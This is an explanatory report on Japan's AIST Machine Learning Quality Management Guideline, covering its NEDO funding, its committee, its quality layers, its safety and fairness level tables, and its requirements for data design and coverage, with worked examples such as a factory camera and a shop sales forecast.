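# AIST's machine learning quality guidelines and Japan's publicly funded AI assurance research

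## What is AIST's machine learning quality guideline, and who paid for it?

The Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline is a Japanese technical document on how to build, check and vouch for products that contain machine learning. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research institute, published the first edition in June 2020 and the fourth in December 2023. A committee of engineers from industry and academia wrote it, modelling it on industrial quality control and machinery safety engineering. Companies are not legally required to follow it.

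AIST and the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO) both belong to Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). The ministry pays for much of its industrial research through NEDO, which draws up programmes, picks institutes, universities and firms to carry out the parts, and pays them under contract. NEDO commissioned AIST to produce the first four editions of the Guideline and paid the whole cost. That arrangement ended in March 2024, at the close of Japan's fiscal 2023.

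### Why a written specification stops working

Developers of ordinary software start by specifying what the program must do, break that into finer requirements, and then test from the details back up to the whole. Yutaka Oiwa (2021), the project's leader at AIST, described how safety engineers apply this method in his slides on drafting the Guideline, *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン策定と標準化の取り組み*. The engineers list every risk in advance, choose a countermeasure for each, assign it to a part of the design, build the parts one by one, and check at the end that every countermeasure is in place. They call the product safe when every risk on the list has been addressed.

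Developers use machine learning when nobody can write out all the rules a program would need. In his slides *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドラインとエコシステムの構築について*, Yoshiki Seo (2024), the AIST researcher who set up the project, gives the example of a program that finds cats in photographs. Cats have whiskers, ears and a tail, but breed, light, camera angle and posture vary too much for a programmer to cover with rules. Training on enough cat pictures produces a program that works, but its makers still do not know what criteria it uses. Oiwa says people use machine learning "reluctantly". It is at a disadvantage in quality control, but conventional programming cannot keep up with the complexity of the real world.

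The safety engineer's routine then breaks down at several points. A model may misjudge a known risk even when the developer has included it in the training data. Inspectors cannot see the structure of what the model has learned, so they cannot tell how much of it their tests cover. Correcting the model in one place has unknown effects elsewhere. The third English edition of AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023) adds problems that arise after delivery. A product's environment changes, and a model trained on older data may perform poorly, so developers have to plan for updates from the start and write them into their contracts. But an update meant to improve the model can make it worse, which software engineers call regression. An attacker can also slip bad examples into the training data, and simple numerical checks will not reveal them, so someone has to investigate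 where the data came from.

AIST's case centred on the commercial trouble this causes companies. Konishi, Oiwa and Seo (2022), in *機械学習品質マネジメントの体系化に向けて*, an article in the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan, described the seller's problems. A firm cannot show customers that it developed the software under proper quality control, so customers hesitate to use it. If the software causes an accident, the firm cannot show that its precautions were reasonable, and it may face product liability out of proportion to its fault. If its software is better than a competitor's, customers cannot see the difference and will not pay for it. They concluded that no company could solve this alone, because buyers and sellers lack a common understanding. AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2020), a short research highlight, said that companies were already asking for a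 common basis and that no standard then covered the whole process of building an AI system.

### What the Guideline takes from functional safety

Makers of industrial plant, trains and cars already had terms for specifying how safe a system must be. Functional safety engineering aims to make control systems fail rarely enough for the harm at stake. Its basic standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. A typical safety function under the standard is an automatic valve that must shut when the pressure in a tank climbs too high. Engineers assess how bad the accident would be and how likely it is without the valve, then derive a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, which sets how reliable the valve has to be.

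For functions that act only now and then, IEC 61508 expresses each level as a probability that the function fails at the moment the plant needs it:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

So a SIL 1 valve may stay open in up to one emergency out of ten, and a SIL 4 valve in no more than one out of ten thousand. For functions in constant use, the standard uses dangerous failures per hour instead. These figures suit hardware, which wears out at rates engineers can measure. Code doesn't wear out, and its faults are design mistakes. For code, IEC 61508 relies on development and testing methods that get stricter with each level, not on a measured failure rate.

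The committee wanted the Guideline to have a place alongside IEC 61508, and Oiwa's slides compare the two. IEC 61508 is a general standard from which sectors derive their own, as the car industry did with ISO 26262. A sector or a single company can derive its own rules from the Guideline in the same way. The committee also tied part of the Guideline's safety scale, the AI safety level (AISL), to the four SILs, and added three lower levels for IT services and smart devices, where mistakes do little harm. AIST attributes the link to strong demand from industry.

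Meeting the Guideline's requirements for the level that matches SIL 2 does not show that a model fails on fewer than one occasion in a hundred, though a reader who knows SILs from hardware could easily think it does. According to a footnote in the third edition, the qualities a product needs from its trained model generally cannot be measured satisfactorily in numbers. Developers therefore show that they have reached a level by checking the data, the model and the development process, much as IEC 61508 treats code. A company that meets the requirements for a level has done the work the committee thought appropriate to that level of risk.

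The committee also tried to write a text that people from both safety-critical fields and AI could use. Oiwa observed that everyone in safety-critical fields knows SILs and compliance is practically compulsory there, while most people with a background in AI have never heard of them. He wrote that suddenly demanding SIL compliance from people in AI would be rather unreasonable and very expensive.

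### Quality in use, external quality, internal quality

The Guideline's central idea is to divide quality into three layers. Quality in use is what the whole product must deliver to its users. External quality is what the product requires of its machine learning component, the part whose behaviour comes from a trained model. Internal quality covers the properties of the data, the model, the software or its operation that developers can check or build in while they work. Developers improve internal quality to reach the required external quality, and external quality to deliver quality in use.

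AIST's example is a module in a self-driving car that recognises objects in images from the front camera. The people in the car need the car to avoid collisions in every condition in which it may drive, which is quality in use. The module must therefore recognise objects correctly in all weathers and at all times of day, which is its external quality. This requires training data that cover those conditions completely. Such completeness is an internal quality, which the developers can improve directly, for instance by collecting more pictures of rain at night.

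A second example, an automated share-trading service, involves no physical harm. The service should earn as much as possible, so its forecasting module should keep prediction errors small and trading results high, which developers pursue by tuning the training parameters. The same scheme fits both examples because the Guideline leaves quality in use open, as it depends too much on the application for a general document to define.

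The Guideline does set a list of external qualities. The third edition has five: safety (also called risk avoidance), AI performance, fairness, privacy and AI security, which means resistance to people who manipulate inputs or training data to undermine the other four. Explainability is not on the list. Seo's slides treat it as a means of achieving quality. They also place ethical questions before quality management, so someone else decides what a just outcome would be and the engineers then work out how to produce it. Below the external qualities, the third edition lists nine internal ones, ranging from problem analysis to maintenance of the system in service.

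Separating the car from its camera module also lets the guideline account for safeguards around the module. AIST holds that nobody can strictly guarantee that a machine learning system always behaves safely, and that real products often get their safety from conventional software around the model. The level required of the module therefore depends on a risk assessment of the whole car. A module with good conventional safeguards around it can have a lower level than one that acts unchecked.

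The names of the layers come from the ISO/IEC 25000 series, a family of international standards on software quality in which Japan played a large part, according to Konishi and colleagues. "Internal quality" means roughly the same in the guideline and the series, but the committee used "external quality" differently because it did not believe that such quality could generally be measured as a number.

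### Who is meant to use it

AIST wrote the Guideline mainly for providers, which offer products or services containing machine learning, and developers, which build the software. One company may be both. The committee had in mind that much of Japan's software industry works to order. A client can adapt the Guideline to its application and include the result in the contract as a specification, and the developer can use it to calculate the hours needed and the price. Oiwa's slides list clearer standards for placing and accepting orders as one of the project's aims. AIST also hoped that end users would refer to the quality levels when judging whether a system is safe, and that outside assessors would base evaluation or certification on them.

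The Guideline is voluntary, so its passages marked as normative bind only companies that have chosen to adopt it. AIST distributes the text without a warranty.

The guideline's third edition applies to supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples that come with the right answer, such as photographs labeled "cat" or "no cat". AIST thought that the basic concept would carry over to reinforcement learning and other methods, and left the details to later revisions. In June 2024, after the fourth edition had appeared, Seo told an audience that the existing Guideline could not be applied to generative AI, such as ChatGPT, or to the large general-purpose models behind it.

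### Four editions in three and a half years

AIST revised its *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* quickly, and the English versions came out several months after the Japanese ones. The dates below are from the guideline's download page, and the summary of changes is based on Seo's slides.

| Edition | Japanese | English | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 June 2020 | 12 February 2021 | Safety and AI performance as goals; eight internal qualities |
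| Second | 5 July 2021 | 4 February 2022 | Fairness and security; nine internal qualities |
| Third | 2 August 2022 | 20 January 2023 | Privacy; security in depth |
| Fourth | 12 December 2023 | Not out by August 2026 | One scheme for all the goals, fairness included; fourteen internal qualities |

AIST's accounts differ slightly on when fairness became a goal of the guideline. AIST (2021), the announcement of the first English edition, lists it as one of three goals, with safety and performance, whereas Seo dates it to the second edition. The second edition gave fairness its own chapter, which may explain the difference.

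The lack of an English fourth edition matters more, because that edition reorganised the whole scheme and raised the number of internal qualities from nine to fourteen. More than two and a half years later, AIST was still promising an English version on its page. Readers who don't read Japanese know the Guideline from its third edition, which predates the reorganisation.

AIST has not published a fifth edition. At a symposium in 2023, it announced that it would deal with generative AI over the fourth and fifth editions. It then wrote a separate Generative AI Quality Management Guideline instead, published in May 2025. A year later, AIST's *AI品質マネジメント講座 第7期のご案内* (2026), a leaflet for a training course, still listed the fourth edition, from 2023, as the latest version of the original Guideline.

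### The committee

The work began in fiscal 2018, and the Committee for Machine Learning Quality Management first met in September 2018, according to slides by AIST (2022). AIST set up the committee with the National Institute of Informatics, a public research institute for computer science. The full committee met a few times a year, and a smaller task force that met about once a week did the drafting.

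Seo's 2024 slides list the members' employers. Members from the car industry worked at Toyota, Honda's research company, Denso and Sumitomo Electric. Others came from the electrical and electronics makers Hitachi, Toshiba, Panasonic and Konica Minolta, and from the computer systems and software companies NEC, Fujitsu, IBM Japan, Ad-Sol Nissin and TechMatrix. Keio University, Tokyo University of Science and the National Institute of Informatics also had members. Shin Nakajima, who worked at both the informatics institute and AIST, was chair, with Seo as his deputy and Oiwa as project leader. METI, NEDO and the Information-technology Promotion Agency, another public body, sent observers.

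According to the foreword to the first edition of AIST's *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2020), the members contributed their personal knowledge as engineers and did not represent their companies' views. Still, the list of members explains a good deal about the result. Carmakers and electrical manufacturers know SILs, and computer companies have experience delivering software to a client's order. Seo's list includes no hospitals, banks, insurers or consumer organisations, although medical care and credit decisions are among the uses AIST cites to show why quality matters.

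### What NEDO paid for, and how much

Public money funded preliminary research in fiscal 2018. The work then came under an older NEDO programme on core technologies for AI and robots in fiscal 2019, and under a new one from fiscal 2020 to 2023. The new programme's title translates roughly as "Development of next-generation artificial intelligence that evolves together with people". NEDO numbers it P20006, and AIST cites it in its publications as JPNP20006.

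NEDO's *「人と共に進化する次世代人工知能に関する技術開発事業」事業原簿* (2025), the official record of the programme, lists AIST as the only contractor for its second research item, methods to evaluate and manage AI that people can trust in the real world. The commission covered the Guideline, worked examples for companies, a software test bed and new ways to measure quality.

NEDO spent 13.85 billion yen on the whole programme from fiscal 2020 to 2024. The budgets for the four years that included the quality work total about 11.5 billion yen and covered 19 research themes, including an English tutor, childcare robots and a new "Black Jack" comic that artists made with the help of AI. The record's summary does not divide the money among the research items because some themes belonged to more than one. The quality theme therefore cost at most about 11.5 billion yen in those years, and probably far less.

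The funding came with economic targets for 2030. The programme was to help raise Japan's labour productivity by at least 20 per cent over 2020, and to help increase the country's share of the world market for robotic process automation, software that takes over routine office work, from a forecast 8 per cent to 12 per cent. NEDO came to doubt that such figures could be traced to one research programme. NEDO's *プロジェクトの説明（公開版）* (2025), slides for the final evaluation, record that it added a more modest goal for the mid-term review of 2022, that five of the themes should each reach sales of a billion yen a year by fiscal 2030. For the quality theme, NEDO asked for at least three cases of companies using the published methods to manage quality in practice. None of these targets concerns accidents or harm. NEDO's separate argument for running the quality work itself was that the work aimed at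 international standards.

According to Seo's slides, METI paid AIST directly from fiscal 2024, while NEDO's slides describe the continued work as AIST's own research theme. These accounts can both be true if AIST ran the theme itself with METI's money. NEDO returned to the field in 2025 with a new project on AI safety.

METI oversees both the institute that wrote the Guideline and the agency that paid for it. It also sent an observer to the committee and took over the funding when the commission ended. This is no scandal for a voluntary industrial standard, but NEDO's evaluations of the project are a funder's assessments of its own programme, even where outside experts sat on the evaluation panel.

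### A standard of "enough"

Konishi and colleagues wrote that Japan would find it hard to compete with the United States and China in developing AI, but had a chance to take the lead in quality management, where it has traditionally been strong. That judgement motivated the project. The team wanted Japan's idea of quality to be adopted worldwide, so it took its proposals to the international standards bodies without waiting for a finished national standard.

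In *AIセーフティーとリスクマネジメントについて*, slides for a government meeting, Seo (2025) wrote that companies cannot use AI in business without taking risks, and that he wanted to create a standard for taking them that tells a company "do this much and it is OK". He argues that complete assurance is impossible and that the cost rises steeply as a developer approaches it. The developer therefore has to stop at some point and accept the remaining risk, which may mean damages, fines and a ruined brand. He considers this defensible when society recognises that the developer did what it should have done and accepts what is left as unavoidable. He compares this with road traffic. Annual deaths in Japan fell from about 16,000 in 1970 to 2,600 in 2023 but never reached zero, and people keep driving because the convenience outweighs the risk for them.

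The project's leaders acknowledged that a standard of this kind would protect companies. Oiwa listed a clearer basis for product liability among the aims, because it would lower the provider's risk. He also expected the public to be safer once bad AI had disappeared from the market. The two aims are compatible if the standard requires high enough quality. If it requires too little, a company that meets it gains a defence in court, with no benefit to the people its product has hurt.

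The Guideline cannot settle by itself what counts as enough. Oiwa's slides place it below laws and social principles and state that it does not define what is right, only what a developer needs in order to achieve it. Seo makes "enough" depend on society's agreement for each application, which a committee of engineers cannot supply. The committee could supply a graded scale with requirements for each grade, but a company still has to judge whether the grade it picked will satisfy a customer or a court. In June 2024, half a year after the fourth edition, Seo listed practical problems with the Guideline, starting with how far a company has to go. He drew up the list for a working group of the AI Quality Management Initiative, the industry association then being founded around AIST's work.

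## How does the guideline decide how much quality a system needs?

A company that adopts the Guideline first lists the ways its product could fail to serve its purpose or violate social expectations, and records the damage each failure would cause. It then decides which functions the trained model will perform and which it will leave to ordinary software or hardware. Finally, it assigns the machine learning component a level for each external quality. Higher levels require the developers to do more work on the data and the model later.

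Of the five external qualities, only AI security has no scale. The scales and criteria barely changed between the third and fourth editions, so people who read only English can still use the third edition for this step.

| External quality | Scale | What decides the level |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (risk avoidance) | AISL 0, 0.1, 0.2, 1, 2, 3, 4 | How bad the harm would be, and whether people could prevent it |
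| AI performance | AIPL 0, 1, 2 | How binding the performance target is |
| Fairness | AIFL 0, 1, 2 | Whether law, personal rights or public acceptance call for equal treatment |
| Privacy | AIPrL 0, 1, 2 | Which protective measures the personal data need |
| AI security | None | A risk assessment that takes account of the other four |

### The two safety tables

Safety here means keeping the component's bad outputs from harming people physically or financially. AIST's examples are a self-driving car that overlooks an object, an inspection system that misses a foreign body in food, and a trading program that exceeds its limits because someone placed sham orders to mislead it. The Guideline has one table for injuries and another for financial losses. In both, the developer picks a row for the severity of the expected harm and a column for what people could do to prevent it.

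| Expected harm to people | No one can prevent it | A person monitoring can prevent it | A person must always check or operate by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several people die at once | * | * | * |
| Death or injury of one person | * | * | * |
| Injury with lasting disability | * | AISL 2 | AISL 1 |
| Serious injury | * | AISL 1 | AISL 0.2 |
| Minor injury | AISL 1 | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.1 |
| Minor injury that the victim can easily avoid | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.1 |
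| No harm expected | AISL 0 | AISL 0 | AISL 0 |

Moving one column to the right usually lowers the level by one step. AIST used decimals for the levels it added below 1 to keep the numbers in order.

| Expected economic harm | No one can prevent it | A person monitoring can prevent it | A person must always check or operate by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to the company's survival | (AISL 4) | (AISL 3) | AISL 2 |
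| Serious damage that shakes the business | (AISL 3) | AISL 2 | AISL 1 |
| Considerable, identifiable damage | AISL 2 | AISL 1 | AISL 0.2 |
| Slightly lower profit | AISL 1 | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.1 |
| No damage expected | AISL 0.1 | AISL 0 | AISL 0 |

Neither table accounts for how often the harm would occur, although likelihood is one of the two factors that determine a SIL. As an exception, the fourth edition lets the developer set a suitable level from a risk assessment where the matching SIL would depend on frequency.

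### Starred cells and the top two levels

If a cell is starred, the developer applies IEC 61508, or the safety standard of the industry concerned, before continuing with the Guideline. This includes any risk of death, even when a person confirms every output. If the analysis produces a SIL, the developer adopts the AISL with the same number. A developer who is using IEC 61508 anyway may do the same for an unstarred cell.

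That analysis can produce a 3 or a 4, and so can the economic table, where AIST printed those levels in brackets. AIST's third edition "does not expect" a machine learning component to carry either level directly, and tells the developer to reconsider the design of the whole system. The fourth edition keeps this rule "for the time being" and leaves requirements for the two levels to future study, so the Guideline has none that an AISL 3 component could meet. A developer can instead move the critical function to conventional equipment that safety engineers know how to assure, until the level required of the model falls to 2 or below.

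AISL 2 is also partly undefined. For analysing the problem, designing the data and covering every case with data, the fourth edition sets its strictest requirements at AISL 1 and leaves any additions for AISL 2 to a later edition. On those points, a component that works under human supervision and could disable someone has to meet the same requirements as one that could seriously injure them.

### A camera beside a machine

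Suppose a factory installs a camera and a model that stops a machine when it recognises a person nearby. If the model misses someone, the machine could seriously injure them. The table gives AISL 1 if a supervisor watches the area and can step in, and AISL 0.2 if the machine never moves until a worker has checked the area and pressed a button. If nobody oversees the machine, the cell has a star, and the factory has to work through IEC 61508 first.

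The Guideline allows the model's required level to drop by one if conventional software monitors the model and overrides its bad outputs, and if established methods can show that this software is good enough. The factory could lay a pressure mat around the machine and have a conventional program stop the machine whenever someone steps on the mat, regardless of the model's output. With the supervisor still in place, the model's required level would then drop from AISL 1 to AISL 0.2.

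The automatic reduction doesn't apply to the unattended machine, because the conventional standard, IEC 61508, takes priority there. The engineers would account for the mat in their IEC 61508 analysis, which would then determine the level the model needs. If the analysis assigned SIL 3 to the model alone, AIST's rule would require them to revise the design, for example by adding the mat.

A model can also be at level 0, when it neither contributes to safety nor interferes with it. This would apply if the mat provided all the protection and the camera only counted passers-by. A model that could restart the machine after the mat had stopped it would interfere with safety, so it would need a level above 0.

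The required level can also change during a product's life. AIST's third edition describes a product that starts at a low level, in a trial with people in attendance, and later runs unattended at a higher one. The company has to raise its quality target when it makes this change. A good record under supervision is useful for the next stage, but the company still has to redo the quality work at the higher level before it removes the supervisor.

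### Performance, fairness and privacy

AI performance concerns how well the component does on average over a long period, where a single wrong output matters little. A shop's forecast of demand is a typical case. The right target differs from product to product, so the AI performance level (AIPL) grades only how binding the target is:

- AIPL 2 applies when the product depends on reaching a set figure, such as an accuracy rate, or when the contract makes that figure a condition of acceptance.
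- AIPL 1 applies when the developers have a target but may miss it at first, for instance because the release date matters more or because they can improve the model during a monitored trial.
- AIPL 0 applies when nobody yet knows which figure to aim for, or when the project will end as a feasibility trial.

A contract that requires 70 per cent accuracy therefore leads to AIPL 2, while a hope of reaching 99 per cent leads to AIPL 1. The service provider sets the level, or the parties to the development agree on it. The same product may also need a safety level. A forecast with good average results could still lead the shop to buy far too much stock once, and the average profit would not show that loss. The developers then have to settle on a compromise between average results and protection against the worst ones, and write it into the requirements.

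The Guideline defines fairness narrowly: the component must not treat inputs differently, by some stated criterion, because of circumstances that the requirements do not count as grounds for the decision. The fairness level (AIFL) is 2 if laws, regulations or social guidelines already call for equal treatment, or if the product handles personal data and its output directly affects a person's rights. It is 1 if the developers can state a clear requirement for the absence of bias, or if the public might reject a product whose fairness nobody could explain. It is 0 if there is no such demand. If several sensitive attributes matter, such as sex and race, the strictest requirement determines the level.

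AIFL 0 also covers products that might seem to need fairness but need uniformly good performance instead. If a system that looks for mechanical damage finds one type of crack more reliably than the others, lowering that rate to match the rest helps nobody. The third edition similarly treats protective equipment, which must be safe for both sexes and every build. AIST counts this as a safety requirement because a developer could otherwise achieve equality by making the equipment worse for some users.

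Unlike the other levels, the privacy level (AIPrL) depends on the measures a company must take to protect privacy. If the law requires the company to process personal data protectively and to take organisational measures, the level is 1. If the company must also use technical means to make it harder to re-identify people, the level is 2. Re-identification is a problem because an attacker can sometimes work out from a trained model whose data went into it. AIPrL 0 covers products that raise no privacy demand, as well as products that threaten people's privacy but can comply with the law through organisational measures alone.

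This makes the privacy scale less useful for deciding how much protection a product needs, because a company must already know which measures the law and the threat require before it can find its level. AIST relies on the law here because a product has to comply with the rules of every country where it is sold. It leaves out the older idea of privacy as a right to be left alone. AIST treats whether a service should profile people at all as a question about the service's purpose, which the company must answer before quality management begins.

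### Why security has no levels

AI security covers only attacks that work through the trained model, such as manipulating its inputs or training data. Breaking into the developers' computers, or crashing the software with malformed input, falls under ordinary information security and its existing standards.

The committee has set no scale for security so far. Since security serves the other four qualities, developers assess the risk in proportion to the levels they have already set for those. They list the people involved, the things worth protecting, the possible attackers and their routes of attack, and deal with the most pressing weaknesses first. They repeat the assessment while the product is in service, since the product and its surroundings change. For the factory camera, a worker could get hurt if someone fooled the model, so the safety level determines how seriously to take the threat.

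The fourth edition warns, though, that making a model more robust against manipulated inputs can expose more about its training data, and that protecting privacy can reduce accuracy or fairness. Its general rule is that social demands usually come before business ones, so a company should accept worse performance for the sake of safety, fairness or privacy as long as the product still meets its business requirements. The rule does not rank safety, fairness and privacy, so developers have to settle conflicts between them case by case.

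### How much depends on judgement

AIST presents the safety tables as criteria for estimating a level, and the estimate depends on how the assessor interprets their wording. The economic table gives no amounts of money to separate "considerable" damage from "serious" damage. The injury table has a row for "death or injury of one person" above separate rows for lasting, serious and minor injuries. Read literally, that row would put a star on every injury to a single person. It is presumably meant for death and the most severe injuries, but the assessor has to infer this.

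This looseness suits the Guideline's purpose, because AIST expects industries and companies to write their own, more specific versions. AIST also notes that IT services may not need a strict risk process for the whole system.

Two careful assessors could therefore reach different levels for the same product. In the factory, one might expect a broken arm and the other a lost hand, which moves the supervised camera from AISL 1 to AISL 2. This difference has little effect, since AISL 2 adds so little to the work on the data. A disagreement about the supervisor matters much more. If one assessor thinks the supervisor would react in time and the other doesn't, the first applies AISL 1 and the second must do a full IEC 61508 analysis. The table sets no reaction time and no test of whether people stay alert after months without a miss. This is a weakness in the method because a company that wants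 to save effort has a reason to trust its supervisor.

AIST does not regard this freedom as a defect. According to the fourth edition, the thinking about safety is well established, but the party facing a risk has to judge each time how much of it to accept. It is hard to decide who that party is when a worker could be injured and the factory could face a claim for damages. In AIST's sample division of tasks between a client and an outside developer, the developer proposes the levels and the client reviews them. Both save money if the level is low, and the sample gives the worker no part in the decision.

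Records make such decisions easier to challenge afterwards. AIST's *Reference Guide to Machine Learning Quality Management* supplies assessment sheets on which a company can plan and record its process. The conference paper *Safety quality management methods in the development of AI modules* also draws up sheets from the Guideline, on the grounds that the method for managing quality in this kind of development was not yet established. Its sheets cover harm to people and economic loss, among other things. A completed sheet shows a customer or a court why the company chose AISL 1, but not whether another assessor would have chosen the same level.

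Ethical choices are separate from quality management and come before it. AIST's example is a self-driving car that cannot avoid hurting someone. The people defining the requirements have to decide what the car should do. AIST reasons that ethical demands come from society and are often unwritten, while engineers can only work towards stated requirements.

The separation is less clean in practice, at least for fairness. The fourth edition acknowledges that there is no single correct view of fairness or privacy and that opinion shifts from year to year, so a company has to study current thinking and choose a position. In its example of a university entrance examination, the marks can be considered fair because everyone sits the same paper, but one can also argue that they reflect unequal schooling and that a fair system would correct them to get closer to each applicant's underlying ability.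 A developer has to choose between these views before measuring any bias, and the fourth edition requires this analysis in its first internal quality, the prior analysis of the problem. The developer also has to settle in advance how to decide whether to abandon the project if the unfairness cannot be corrected.

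## What must developers do with the data and the model?

After a company has set the levels for its machine learning component, its developers turn to the internal qualities. AIST sorts these into five groups that roughly follow the order of development. The fourth edition adds five qualities to the nine in the third.

| Group | Internal quality | What developers have to do | New in the fourth edition |
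|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and data design | A-0 Prior analysis of the problem | Clarify what safety, performance, fairness, privacy and security mean for this product | Yes |
| | A-1 Problem domain analysis | List the conditions in which the component will work | |
| | A-2 Data design | Choose the combinations of conditions that the data must contain | |
| Datasets | B-1 Coverage | Collect enough varied data for each chosen combination | |
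| | B-2 Uniformity | Keep the proportions found in real use | |
| | B-3 Adequacy of data | Make sure each record is correct, current, genuine and properly labelled | |
| | B-4 Adequacy for particular external qualities | Adjust the data for fairness and privacy | Yes |
| Model | C-1 Correctness | Get the right answers on the prepared data | |
| | C-2 Stability | Get the right answers on inputs outside the prepared data | |
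| | C-3 Adequacy for particular external qualities | Adjust the model for fairness, privacy and security | Yes |
| Software | D-1 Reliability | Make the ordinary program code work as specified | |
| | D-2 Other software measures | Protect the model with access limits and attack monitoring | Yes |
| Operation | E-0 Monitoring and records | Keep evidence of how the system behaves in service | Yes |
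| | E-1 Maintaining quality | Keep up with change without making the system worse | |

Four of the five additions bring fairness, privacy and security into the main scheme. In the third edition, AIST covered the points specific to these topics in separate chapters, and developers had to work out where each point belonged in the process.

A-0 covers the analysis that comes before any data design. For safety, AIST recommends established hazard analysis methods, such as those in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262. For fairness, developers trace how a sensitive attribute such as sex could influence the output through other attributes, since deleting it from the data does not help if something else reveals it. For privacy, they check what the people in the data agreed to. For example, if people supplied face photographs for a program that estimates age, using them to train a program that guesses race would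 go beyond that consent.

B-4 and C-3 continue this work at later stages. Developers measure fairness first on the dataset and then on the model's output. The metric depends on how the company defines fairness, and may compare how often each group receives a correct decision or a favourable one. At AIFL 1, developers try to close any gap in the output and record what remains. At AIFL 2, they have to try several methods and, if the gap persists, consider extra measures during operation. For privacy, they look for outliers in the data, because models tend to memorise unusual records, which an attacker may be able to identify. C-3 also requires developers to check the origin of any pre-trained model they build on, since someone may have tampered with it.

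D-2 applies to the software around the model. Attackers often learn how a model behaves by sending it many inputs, so developers consider limiting how often one user can query it. E-0 supports all the external qualities. It gives the company records it can use to show customers that quality has not dropped since delivery, and to find the cause if it has.

### From safety levels to requirements

The nine older qualities have graded requirements, most of them at levels 1 to 3. Uniformity has separate grades for safety (S1, S2) and for performance and fairness (E1, E2). The fourth edition sets these minimums:

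| Level of the component | A-1, A-2, B-3, C-1, C-2, D-1 | B-1, E-1 | B-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISL 0.1 | 1 | 1 | S1 |
| AISL 0.2 | 2 | 2 | S2 |
| AISL 1 | 3 | 3 | S2 |
| AISL 2 to 4 | 3, additions to follow | 3, additions to follow | S2, additions to follow |
| AIPL 1 | 1 | 1 | E1 |
| AIPL 2 | 2 | 2 | E2 |
| AIFL 1 | 1 | 2 | E2 |
| AIFL 2 | 2 | 3 | E2 |

Fairness demands more on coverage and on maintaining quality because gaps in the data are a major cause of unfair results.

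The factory camera that stops a machine while a supervisor watches is at AISL 1, so its developers must already reach level 3 on everything except uniformity. If the factory adds a pressure mat and the camera drops to AISL 0.2, level 2 is enough. The economic table leads to level 3 for less serious harm. A program that orders stock without anyone checking it is at AISL 1 if its mistakes can only lower profits slightly.

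### Describing the world the component will meet

In problem domain analysis (A-1), developers describe the conditions of use as attributes, each with a list of possible values. For a module that recognises traffic lights, AIST suggests the colour of the light, whether it is day or night, and the weather. A red light on a clear night is one combination of values.

Deciding how much detail to include is hard because nobody can list everything. If developers overlook a condition that matters, they will probably leave it out of both the training data and the test data. Testing will then miss the fault, which will appear in the final trials of the whole system or after delivery.

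AIST therefore ranks the candidates. Developers should nearly always treat a difference as an attribute if it changes the correct output, if the specification mentions it, or if it is likely to reduce performance, as darkness is. They can leave to training the differences that people cannot put into words, such as the many ways of writing the figure 8, and those that a program can generate by shifting or rotating a picture.

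The requirements at each level concern how thoroughly developers search for risks:

- At level 1, they consider what could cause the main losses of quality, record the result and reflect it in the design of the data.
- At level 2, they analyse the risks to the whole system by a reasonably complete engineering method. They decide which risks need countermeasures and which attributes of the input correspond to them, and they record how they chose the final list.
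- At level 3, they also search earlier work on similar environments and applications, their own and other people's. They apply a method such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it.

AIST suggests starting the search with standard hazard lists, including a general 26-item list from NASA. Developers can then add hazards from records of earlier systems, the client's knowledge of the business and unusual cases from the feasibility trial.

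Developers also have to separate conditions that cannot occur from conditions that are rare. For a car in Tokyo, they can exclude snow in summer but not snow in winter. Without this step, nobody can tell later whether a gap in the data is a mistake.

### The shop with 1,400 situations

Data design (A-2) deals with the number of combinations. AIST's example is a component that forecasts a shop's sales from five attributes:

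- kind of day: Monday, midweek, Friday, Saturday, holiday
- weather: sunny, cloudy, light rain, heavy rain, snow
- time: seven periods from morning to midnight
- season: four
- event nearby: yes or no

This gives 5 × 5 × 7 × 4 × 2 = 1,400 situations. The third English edition gives 700, which is the product without the last attribute. The fourth edition corrects the total for the same list. Excluding snow in summer removes only 70 of the 1,400. AIST expects many real systems to have 10,000 to a million combinations, and most of those would have few or no records.

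If there are only 10 to 20 combinations of attribute values, AIST tells developers to cover them all. Otherwise, developers use a technique from software testing and define "cases" that each fix only some of the attributes, such as "snow at midnight". One record can belong to several cases. Under pair-wise coverage, every pair of values from two different attributes is a case, and the data must contain each of them.

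The shop has 205 such pairs, of which 25 combine weather with kind of day, 35 combine time with kind of day, and 145 come from the other eight pairings of attributes. Each situation contains ten pairs, one for each pairing of attributes. At least 35 situations are needed, because each contains only one of the 35 pairs of time and kind of day. Thirty-five are enough if the developers rotate weather, season and events through the grid of times and kinds of day.

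This replaces 1,400 situations with 35. Pair-wise coverage ensures that snow occurs with holidays, snow with evenings, and holidays with evenings, but the data may still lack a snowy holiday evening, so a model that fails only when all three coincide could pass. To rule this out, the developers would need triple-wise coverage and at least 175 situations, the number of combinations of time, weather and kind of day. They also need many records per case. With one record for each of the 35 situations, snow at midnight would occur exactly once, which is far too little to estimate how often the model gets it wrong.

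AIST grades data design as follows:

- Level 1 requires cases for the main risk factors, for risks that arise from several factors together, and for major risks combined with the most important differences in the environment.
- Level 2 adds pair-wise coverage for the risk factors that developers consider particularly important. If snow is one of them, they pair it with each kind of day, time of day, possible season and event state. This makes 17 pairs, which seven situations can cover.
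- Level 3 requires developers to set a coverage criterion on engineering grounds and to include every case it implies. They choose between pair-wise, triple-wise or another criterion according to the use and the severity of the risk, and may set a different one for each risk.

AIST sets no minimum strength for the criterion, so one team at level 3 could reasonably settle on 35 situations for the shop and another on 175. The developers have to justify their choice, and their records matter more here than the number of situations.

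### Why rare dangers pull the data in two directions

Developers must next fill the cases with data. Coverage (B-1) concerns variation within a case that nobody named as an attribute. For example, a set of pictures might contain plenty of red lights at night, but all from one city with one style of signal post. A program meant to recognise cats might have been trained only on calico cats.

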